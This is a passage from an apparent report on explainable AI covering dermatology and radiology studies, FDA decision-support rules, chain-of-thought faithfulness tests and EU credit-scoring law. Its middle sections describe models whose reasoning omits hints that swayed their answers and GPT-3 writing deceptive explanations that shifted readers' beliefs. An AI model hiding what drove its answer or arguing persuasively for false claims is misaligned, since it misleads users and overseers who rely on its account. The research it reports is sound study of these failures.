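Doctors with more experience in dermoscopy (examining the skin through a magnifying instrument) gained slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely performed it did best with advice alone, and their accuracy fell the most when they also saw explanations. This is some evidence that people need knowledge of the subject to use an explanation, although the correlation was only 0.2.

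Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with an improved system and tracked the eye movements of 76 dermatologists in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*. This time, explanations raised accuracy significantly (P = 0.013).

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 | 76 |
| AI's own accuracy on test images | 81% | 86.5% |
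| Doctors' accuracy with the AI's diagnosis | 72.3% | 79.9% |
| Doctors' accuracy with explanations too | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| Features in the explanation | All that the AI detected | Only the most certain |
| Other tasks for each image | Rating confidence and trust | None |

Chanda and colleagues suggest three reasons why the results differ. Participants in 2025 only had to diagnose. They saw shorter explanations, which were more likely to be right because the system left out low-confidence features. The AI was also more accurate.

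A more accurate AI would make explanations look better even if they only encouraged doctors to defer to it. The on-site part of the 2025 study is weak evidence of this. Its 25 dermatologists made 400 diagnoses in each round. With explanations, they agreed with the AI 13 more times and made about 9 more correct diagnoses. This means they accepted right advice roughly 11 more times and wrong advice roughly 2 more times. If the AI was as accurate on these images as on the full test set, it gave about six times as much right advice as wrong. Both $a$ and $b$ would then have risen by three or four points, and the gap between them would have stayed about the same. The numbers are small, and the gain in accuracy in this part of the study was not significant by itself.

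Practice could also explain some of the improvement, because the doctors always saw the images with plain advice first and with explanations a few weeks later. Chanda and colleagues point to research in which doctors were poor at recognising medical images they had seen before, but that research was on radiology. Practice can't easily explain the difference between the two studies, though, because both used this order.

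The difference between the two studies' gains (0.9 and 2.8 points) may be due to chance. The published P-values imply that each gain has a standard error of about one percentage point. Even if explanations had the same true effect in both studies, the measured gains would differ by this much about one time in five. A true gain of two points would fit both results. That would be worth having if it had no drawbacks, but in both studies the doctors with explanations were still less accurate, on average, than the AI was on its test images.

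### Other studies of medical imaging

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. About two thirds of the studies (33) had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated only eight as having a low risk of bias. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that explanations increased it. Of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions, 23 found an improvement. Only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, and two found mixed results or no effect.

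The 23 positive results on decisions probably overstate how much explanations help, because the review includes comparisons with no AI as well as comparisons with unexplained AI. In one of its examples, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with the AI's predictions alone and 88.5% with predictions and saliency maps, but the gain from adding the maps was not significant. Of the changes of mind that the maps prompted, 31% were wrong.

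Other studies with a low risk of bias were also discouraging. In one, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's predictions and heatmaps while they treated real patients, and did not change their diagnoses. In another, 28 clinicians diagnosed breast cancer less accurately as the explanations became more detailed. A study of 27 ophthalmologists found that the doctors often overestimated how well they understood explanations, which is a problem for the many studies that rely on clinicians' own ratings.

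Ud Din and colleagues are more optimistic about explanations that make doctors compare possibilities. In one study, ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis, much as Miller proposes in his evaluative AI, and their accuracy improved. Another study showed 16 clinicians similar past cases and also found a benefit. Both studies were small, and the largest study favouring counterfactuals tested 118 people who were not medical experts.

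Some positive results come from experiments that could not have detected overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but participants received only correct advice, so anyone who accepted all of it would have got every case right.

### The fourth condition

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can count as a device. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from this category. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

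1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory-test instrument, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its maker intends it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

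Software that fails any of the four conditions is a device, and its maker may have to satisfy the FDA's experts before selling it. If the software meets all four, it doesn't need that review, and each doctor evaluates it instead.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers tell doctors four kinds of things:

- the software's purpose, and which professionals and patients it is for
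- what information it needs, how to obtain it and how good the data must be
- in plain language, how the algorithm works in general, what data its developers used and how it performed in clinical studies, including any groups of patients for whom its performance is untested or variable
- for each patient, the relevant facts and anything that is missing or unexpected in the data

These recommendations are not binding, and makers can satisfy the law in other ways, but the recommendations call for much more than a saliency map or a list of credits. In one FDA example, a program uses the radiologist's report and other records to suggest follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics and disclose its purpose and overall performance. It still fails because the doctor can't tell which information it took from the records, whether its training and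 test data were independent and representative, or which variables influenced the recommendation. A program that ranks treatments for depression fails because it does not provide the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or show which studies best match the patient.

The FDA also rules out software for critical, urgent decisions, because a doctor making one is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. The agency says that urgency also worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's suggestions. A doctor with this bias may follow bad advice or fail to act because no alert appeared. The FDA therefore does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would regulate the same program if it predicted the risk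 over the next 24 hours.

The law firm Covington notes that the FDA has not defined when a decision is time-critical. It also points out that the 2026 guidance relaxes the 2022 version, which generally required software to offer a list of options. The FDA now tolerates a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate, though it does not say how developers should decide when that is so. Because a list forces the doctor to choose, a single recommendation is easier to accept without thinking, which was Miller's objection to recommendations in general.

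The first condition excludes image analysis regardless of how well a doctor could check the result. The FDA adds only that it has regulated such products for many years. A program may use a radiologist's written description of a scan, but it becomes a device if it analyses the scan itself. The melanoma systems would therefore be devices, even though they point to features that a dermatologist can look for in the image.

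The third condition covers only recommendations to professionals, so software for patients and caregivers cannot qualify for the exclusion, however clearly it explains its recommendations. Congress accepted self-evaluation as a substitute for regulation only from licensed professionals. The FDA still does not review all software for patients and caregivers, because under separate policies it leaves some low-risk software alone.

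### Does the evidence support the rule?

The fourth condition concerns the maker's intent and the FDA's recommendations concern its disclosures, but neither requires evidence that doctors reject bad recommendations. Jabbour told The Hospitalist, a medical publication, that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could reduce the harm from biased AI, although nobody had established that they do. She then tested this in an experiment and found that they didn't. Ud Din and colleagues similarly conclude that the evidence does not support the assumption that any explanation makes AI safer.

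Two details of the melanoma studies raise doubts about the rule. The FDA wants software to show what is unknown about a patient so that doctors can judge the strength of a recommendation. The display in the 2024 study indicated when the AI was uncertain, but Chanda and colleagues found that doctors' trust was almost the same whether the AI's confidence was high (6.95 out of 10) or low (6.96). The rule also excludes urgent decisions, but that clearly does not prevent overreliance. Participants had two weeks to diagnose 15 images and could stop and resume whenever they liked, though some may have hurried anyway.

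Doctors are also in a poor position to judge a system as a whole. Sánchez describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time and could not easily have worked out these error rates. The current guidance treats sepsis alarms as devices, so the fourth condition would not exempt this one. But a program that predicts complications a year after a lung transplant could be exempt under the guidance, and a doctor would need much longer to notice that it was unreliable.

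The recommended disclosures could help here, since they include the results of clinical studies. A doctor who reads that nobody has tested a program on patients over 80 can decide not to use it for them. This works only if the developer looked for the problem and reported it honestly. It is a weaker form of self-evaluation, because the doctor has to trust the developer's description of the program.

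None of the experiments described here directly tests the rule. Jabbour's study, the melanoma studies and those that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed all involved medical images, which the law already excludes. They mostly tested heatmaps or lists of features, without the information about training data and clinical studies that the FDA recommends. Doctors might do better with that information, but they might not read it.

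### The case for relying on doctors

Much of the software the law exempts gives advice that doctors can check. A program that warns about an interaction between two drugs can link to the official drug label, and one that lists treatments for kidney failure can show which guideline it used and how the patient matches it. A doctor can confirm such advice from a source they would trust anyway. Explanations have helped people with similar tasks, such as checking an answer about Einstein's birthplace against an encyclopedia. The doctor also isn't evaluating alone, because other experts wrote the guideline.

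Doctors have long used textbooks and journal articles that no agency approved in advance, and they remain responsible for how they use them. It would be odd to require official review just because a computer finds the relevant page. Review also takes time and money, and it could keep useful software from patients. Covington reports that critics of the 2022 guidance argued that the FDA had gone beyond the statute and was holding back innovation. Even unexplained advice can help. It raised doctors' accuracy by six points in the 2024 melanoma study.

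The law also lets the government bring exempt software back under device regulation, after giving notice and taking comments, if it finds that the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But someone has to discover the danger first, and that can take a long time, as it did with the sepsis model.

This case is much weaker for predictions. A doctor can check that a program has the patient's weight and blood pressure right, but can't look up whether the patient's real risk of a heart attack is 8% or 20%. The FDA explicitly allows for methods based on AI and machine learning in its recommendations, and it recommends the same kinds of disclosure for them as for a program that looks up guidelines. This makes it look strange to draw the line at images. When software marks suspicious spots on the screen during a colonoscopy, the doctor can check each one by looking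 at it. In a trial that Sánchez cites, such software raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. This software counts as a device, while a risk score that nobody can check at the bedside may be exempt.

The FDA could find out whether the fourth condition works by testing doctors on faulty software. It already says that some developers may need usability testing to show that they meet the condition. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers replaced the explanations for recommended insulin doses with shuffled ones in ten cases, without telling the doctors. A developer could similarly make some of the recommendations wrong and report how many of the wrong ones doctors rejected with and without the disclosures.

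## When a language model explains itself

Suppose the bank replaces its scoring program with a large language model, a program such as ChatGPT that writes text one short piece at a time. A loan officer pastes in each application and asks whether to lend and why. For one applicant, the model writes that the bank should refuse because the repayments would take up too much of the applicant's income. The officer needs no training to read this explanation, unlike a list of Shapley values, and a colleague might have given the same one.

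LIME and SHAP run the model on altered inputs, so their results depend at least partly on how the output changes. A language model's explanation, by contrast, is just more text from the same model. It might give a good reason to refuse, accurately describe what led to the recommendation, do both, or do neither.

### Reasons and records

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case in which a model's explanation didn't fully match its computation. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. That explanation justifies the answer, 95, but leaves out part of what the model did. Someone can check the answer by redoing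 the sum, but this won't tell them how the model adds.

Users often mistake a language model's explanation for an account of how it reached its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses included a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answers. Three people who knew a lot about language models strongly disagreed, and one of them said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

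A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer. The model uses this text as input when it produces the answer, so the chain can affect the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. Developers train reasoning models to write especially long chains, which the models keep separate from the final answer.

This makes a chain of thought a more plausible record of the computation, and many researchers treat it as one. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought. In about 22% of them, and in 14 of the 35 medical papers, the method or a safety claim depended on the chain accurately describing the model's reasoning.

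### Hints that the explanation leaves out

The best-known tests of this assumption put something in the prompt that should not affect the answer. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, the prompt contained worked examples in which the correct answer always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often picked that letter for the new question too. Accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern but argued in detail for the wrong answers.

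Later tests use a more standard procedure:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those chains acknowledge the hint.

The resulting faithfulness rate is

$$\frac{\text{switches to the hinted answer where the chain acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all switches to the hinted answer}}$$

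In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test with six types of hint. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint 25% of the time. The rate for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was 39%. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long chain is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

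Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, some of them released in late 2025 or early 2026. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and 10,276 answers changed to match one. About 70% of the chains acknowledged the hint, but the rate ranged from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. The type of hint mattered a lot:

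| Hint | Chains that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The loan officer is most likely to supply the kind of hint that models often leave out of their explanations. If she mentions that her manager is inclined to refuse the loan, the model may recommend refusal and cite only the applicant's debts.

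The percentages depend heavily on how the chains are judged. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether each chain relied on the hint. A second method, which accepted chains containing certain keywords and sent the rest to three other models, gave an overall rate of 83%. For the professor hint, it gave 97% instead of 54%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier rate, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. So the rise from 25% in 2025 to 70% in 2026 doesn't show that models improved by that much. Young also didn't test any closed models, such as later versions of Claude.

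Young found another gap, between the chains and the final answers, that matters more to most users. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. If the bank writes its letter from the final answer, the applicant may get an explanation that omits an influence the chain mentioned.

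Hints are artificial, and omissions seem to be rarer without them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for rationalisation on ordinary questions and attributed what they found to a leaning towards "yes" or "no". A model with such a leaning might give the same answer when asked whether one river is longer than another and whether it is shorter, with a plausible argument each time. They found rates of up to 13% in models in commercial use, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it wrote a chain first. The last two rates are much lower than the hint results for the same models, partly because the hint test counts only cases where an irrelevant influence has already changed the answer.

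### Is an omission unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test does not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A model performs a huge number of operations at once, so any short account in words must leave most of them out. A chain of thought that omits the hint could still describe other steps that mattered.

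Researchers took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. The model's answer changed for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for 60% in one, so those chains must have contributed to the answer.

Their other main test is less convincing. They had models write many chains for the same question and measured how often at least one mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor hint, the figure was close to 90% with 16 chains. But if each chain independently has a chance $p$ of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of $k$ chains does so is

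$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With 16 chains, a $p$ of 13% is enough to reach about 90%, but a loan officer who reads one chain would still miss the influence most of the time. The other models stayed below 50% for the professor hint, and extra chains made little difference for the other two types of hint.

Zaman and Srivastava are right that omitting a hint from a chain of thought doesn't prove the rest of the chain is false. But the omission may be the whole problem for the refused applicant. If the manager's opinion tipped the decision, a letter that mentions only her debts will lead her to fix the wrong thing, even if the debts also played a part.

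Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish between kinds of failure. A chain that gives arguments for a planted answer is actively misleading, while one that leaves out a shortcut, as in the addition example, may be useful once someone has validated it. In a third kind, the chain contains a visible mistake that the model silently corrects, for example by giving a triangle's longest side as 16 and later using the right value, 13. A careful reader can catch that mistake without access to the model, but finding a hidden shortcut usually requires looking inside the model.

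Chains can therefore be useful as warnings. The officer learns something important if she reads in the chain that the manager's view settled the matter, but she can't conclude that the view had no effect just because it isn't mentioned.

### Which steps mattered

Even a complete chain of reasoning would help people evaluate a model only if they could tell which parts influenced what the model wrote next. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether 80 people with university degrees could do this. They used chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote while solving school arithmetic problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next sentence again. If its meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as having mattered. Participants saw four earlier sentences and had to pick the one that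 mattered.

Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Nobody got half the questions right. On the 25 questions where at least half the participants agreed, the most common answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants spent most of a minute on a typical question. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a significant difference.

One problem concerned a man who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model wrote, "Each sprint is 60 meters." Deleting the earlier sentence that restated the problem, including the 60 metres, changed nothing, presumably because the model could still get the number from the problem itself. A reader would pick that sentence as the source, but the one that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."

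The test is demanding because participants had to identify what made the model write a particular sentence, which is often a matter of phrasing. It doesn't show which sentences affected the final answer. Someone who failed it could still follow the arithmetic and confirm that the man runs 540 metres a week. Participants could therefore evaluate the model's answer even though they were poor at evaluating the model from its chain.

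### The radiology trial

Doctors who read a chain of thought mostly want to know whether the diagnosis is right. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Each case had a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The other three each received a different form of advice from GPT-4: a plain diagnosis with little or no explanation, a differential diagnosis (a ranked list of five possibilities with short justifications), or a chain of thought leading to one diagnosis.

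| | Plain diagnosis | Differential diagnosis | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' gain over no AI, in percentage points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first on list) | 80% |
| Doctors followed right advice | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Doctors followed wrong advice | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation given with the diagnosis was correct. For the differential diagnosis, the last two rows show how often doctors followed the first diagnosis listed.

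Doctors scored 7.2 points higher when they saw the model's chain of thought than when they saw only its diagnosis (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2). This is one of the more encouraging results for explanations in medicine. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

The table supports that conclusion only when the chain of thought is compared with the differential diagnosis. Doctors who saw a chain of thought followed wrong advice about as often as doctors who saw a plain diagnosis. They did better partly because they accepted more of the right advice and partly because the advice was right more often. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step made it right in about one more case in 20. If doctors accept about 90% of right advice, that increase alone could account for up to 4.5 points of the 7.2-point improvement.

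Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. The chain of thought still had an advantage in a regression that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But it had no significant advantage when they kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Each group had only 23 to 30 doctors, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

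The differential diagnosis result is surprising because smaller studies had found that showing doctors several possibilities helped. In this study, most doctors followed the first item on the list even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options may have looked like a complete set. A ranked list also contains a recommendation, which Miller wanted to remove.

### Explanations for false answers

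A language model can write an explanation for almost any answer. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how much harm a false explanation does. GPT-3 completed the sentences "This is TRUE because…" and "This is FALSE because…" for real and fake news headlines. Then 589 people rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw the AI's verdict with or without an explanation, and could revise their rating.

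A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. People who scored well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected. People who said they knew the subject were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

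Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This difference may exaggerate how persuasive deceptive explanations are. Someone who already doubts a fake headline has little reason to change her rating when an honest explanation agrees with her, while a deceptive one gives her something new to consider.

Readers did have some defence. An explanation can consist of true statements that don't support its conclusion, and false headlines were less believable when the deceptive explanation had this flaw. Spotting it requires no outside knowledge, only attention to whether the conclusion follows. Checking the facts is harder, even for researchers. An earlier version of the paper by Danry and colleagues includes a set of trivia questions, and one of its examples counts it as true that an aircraft's black box is black. It labels as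 deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange, which is correct. (The published results use only the headlines.)

### Sources and inconsistencies

In a second study, Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions and answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. As before, $a$ is the share of right answers that people accepted, and $b$ is the share of wrong answers they accepted.

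| What came with the answer | $a$ | $b$ | $a-b$ | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 | 51.5% |

The gap starts out negative because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which improved their evaluative capacity. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have been about 72% with explanations alone and about 69% with sources alone. A company that looked only at accuracy could therefore prefer explanations, even though they make people worse at rejecting errors.

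Most participants (189 of 308) never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they had sources but opened none. People chose whether to click, so some of this difference may be due to other differences between those who clicked and those who didn't. Some participants treated the mere presence of links as a sign of credibility. The links in this study were real and mostly accurate, but Kim and colleagues cite other research in which popular AI tools invented sources or made statements that their sources did not support.

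Some wrong answers came with explanations that contradicted them. One such answer was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had such contradictions, and they may have been easier, which could account for some of the difference.

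### What a reader can check

A written explanation helps people evaluate a model when it leads them to evidence that doesn't depend on the model's word, as Fok and Weld's theory would predict. Suppose the model tells a loan officer that repayments would take up 55% of an applicant's income. The applicant's payslips show £2,500 a month and the repayments come to £1,100, so the true figure is 44%. The officer can find this mistake in a minute without knowing anything about language models. If the model writes that the applicant's work history "suggests instability", the officer has nothing to recalculate and must rely on her own judgement of that history.

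Formal proofs go furthest in letting people check a model's work without trusting the model. A mathematician can have a model write a proof in a language that a small checking program can read. The program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Nobody even has to follow the argument, though someone must still make sure that the formal statement matches what the mathematician wanted to prove.

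Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a question into a program, and ordinary software runs the program to get the answer. The program is an accurate record of how the software calculated the answer. It doesn't show why the model translated the question as it did, and the method doesn't work for open-ended questions that nobody can turn into code.

A loan officer who can't check anything could ask the model to argue for the opposite decision. Kim and colleagues made their materials similarly, by asking ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and then why the wrong answer was correct. If the case for lending reads as well as the case for refusing, the officer shouldn't prefer either because of how well it is written.

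The bank could run its own hint test to find out whether the manager's opinion affects the model's recommendations, which none of these checks reveals. It could submit 200 old applications, each with and without a note that the manager favours refusal, and count how many recommendations change. This would measure the influence directly, but somebody at the bank would first have to suspect that the note mattered.

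## What people affected by a decision can check under European law

The mistakes a refused loan applicant can find are mostly about her own life, which she knows better than the bank does. She has only her own refusal to examine, doesn't know how the bank treated anyone else, and has no old applications to run through its program. She also had no say in which program the bank bought.

### What one refusal can reveal

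Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, work out what an applicant would have to show for a bank to reverse a refusal by its own standards. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It can't know who will, so it picks a threshold $\tau$ and lends whenever the probability of repayment is higher than that. For an applicant with details $x$, the correct decision is then

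$$d(x)=\begin{cases}\text{lend} & \text{if } P(\text{repays}\mid x)>\tau\\ \text{refuse} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The bank's actual decision can differ from this because its model estimates the probability badly or because it has the wrong $x$.

A wrong $x$ is the easiest error for her to find. If the bank's file includes a court judgment against someone else with the same name, she will see at once that it isn't hers. If the model approves her after the bank corrects the file, the bank can't defend the refusal without doubting its own model. She needs a list of the details the bank used and a way to have the model run again on the corrected ones, but she doesn't need to know how the model works.

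She may also notice that the program is missing a relevant fact. Suppose her income fell last year because she was on parental leave, and the program has no field for that. Its score may be right in general for people with the same recorded details and still be wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues compare someone who supplies a missing fact to a student accused of cheating who shows the professor her drafts. The new fact only helps if somebody at the bank has the authority to take it into account.

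Standard explanations give a refused loan applicant weaker grounds. For example, LIME might indicate that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, which contradicts common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, even if common sense is right, this conflict shows only that the model is inaccurate somewhere near her case. This is true of most models, and her refusal could still be correct. The researchers reach similar conclusions about counterfactuals and Anchor's rules.

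A better argument would be that equally good models disagree about her. Training a model involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers it starts from. Suppose the bank trains 100 models that differ only in such choices, and 60 refuse her while 40 accept her. Whichever decision is correct, at least 40 of the models are wrong, so a model picked at random has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. This would be strong grounds for a review, but only the bank can train the other models, so she would have to take its word for the result.

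Discrimination is even harder to check. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, argue that a true statement such as "you would have got the loan if you had been born here" is enough to justify a demand for review. But the bank chooses which counterfactuals to send, and even a helpful bank will pick things the applicant can change, such as her savings. To rule out discrimination, the bank would have to test every forbidden characteristic and every combination of them, because the program might refuse her for being both foreign and a woman but not for either alone. With $k$ characteristics there are $2^k-1$ combinations, or 31 for five characteristics.

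Even all 31 answers would cover only her own case, not how the program treats a group. She also can't tell whether the developer tested the program properly, for example on recent data. Huang and Grote don't think ordinary people should have to judge a model's reliability. They would leave that to experts, with the public assured that the experts have done it.

### The ten-euro phone contract

An Austrian woman, known in court papers as CK, wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because a credit-scoring firm, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had used an automated assessment and found her not creditworthy enough. Her attempt to find out why resulted in the leading European ruling on explanations, the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025.

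CK relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Scholars had long disagreed over whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the regulation uses the word "explanation" only in recital 71, part of its preamble.

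The firm told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit standing. This seemed inconsistent with a refusal over €10 a month, and the Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that the information was untrue. CK could therefore see that something was wrong with the explanation without knowing anything about scoring, but she could not find out what had really happened.

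The Vienna court appointed an expert to say what the firm should disclose. The expert's list included the data the firm had used about CK, the formula, the value the firm had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the firm would also have to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would have given her the comparison cases that a refused applicant normally lacks.

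The Court of Justice held that people have a genuine right to an explanation, and that the explanation must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. It compared the word "meaningful" across the language versions of the regulation. In some versions the word emphasizes usefulness or relevance, in others importance, and in German and English it can also mean that the information is easy to understand. The court decided that the information must have all of these qualities.

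Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't use a complex formula to contest the decision, even if it is accurate, and contesting the decision is the main purpose of the right. A description of every step fails for the same reason. But the firm can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse not to explain the decision. It also had to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the one behind the refusal.

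The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is essentially a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter and colleagues had proposed partly with the GDPR in mind. It would be short and easy to understand, but the examples above show its limits. If the firm had confused CK with somebody else, a sentence about her age or address might not reveal the mistake. A copy of the data would be more useful to her, and the court noted that a different part of Article 15 already entitles her to one.

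Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a firm that makes this argument must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, and the ruling forbids such blanket exclusions.

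The ruling thus combines self-evaluation with delegation. CK checks her own data and decides whether the stated reasons make sense in her case. Where the firm claims secrecy, she depends on officials to read what she can't. The officials may also depend on others, as the Vienna judges did when they appointed their expert.

The Court of Justice said less about who checks that the explanation is true. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be useless if no one could tell when firms sent false information. The Court of Justice did not require the expert's list of comparison scores. It told authorities and courts to balance interests, but did not explicitly tell them to test the explanation against the program. A data protection authority could do so, since the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs for its work.

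### When a score counts as a decision

The right in Article 15(1)(h) mainly concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing". In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, it is one if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The court rejected scoring firms' earlier argument that they only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision.

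But a refused customer can't see inside the lender either, so it is hard for her to prove that it drew strongly on the score. Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed this problem on 21 October 2026. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows soon afterwards, courts presume that the score was the cause. Hubrig (2026) calls this a lightning-and-thunder rule in the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts").

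SCHUFA won all four appeals that day, and the cases went back to a court in Dresden. But *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under the ruling's reasoning, SCHUFA has to explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed the ratings against each other where a score was decisive. It can't refuse simply by calling the method a business secret.

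Hubrig objects that this fuller explanation is available only to people who have already suffered a disadvantage. SCHUFA has records on about 68 million people, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the German consumer federation vzbv. Under the ruling, someone who just wants to know how the bureau weighs her data has no right to find out. People can therefore use the right to examine individual refusals after the fact, but it is of little use for evaluating the scoring system before it affects them.

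### What the AI Act adds

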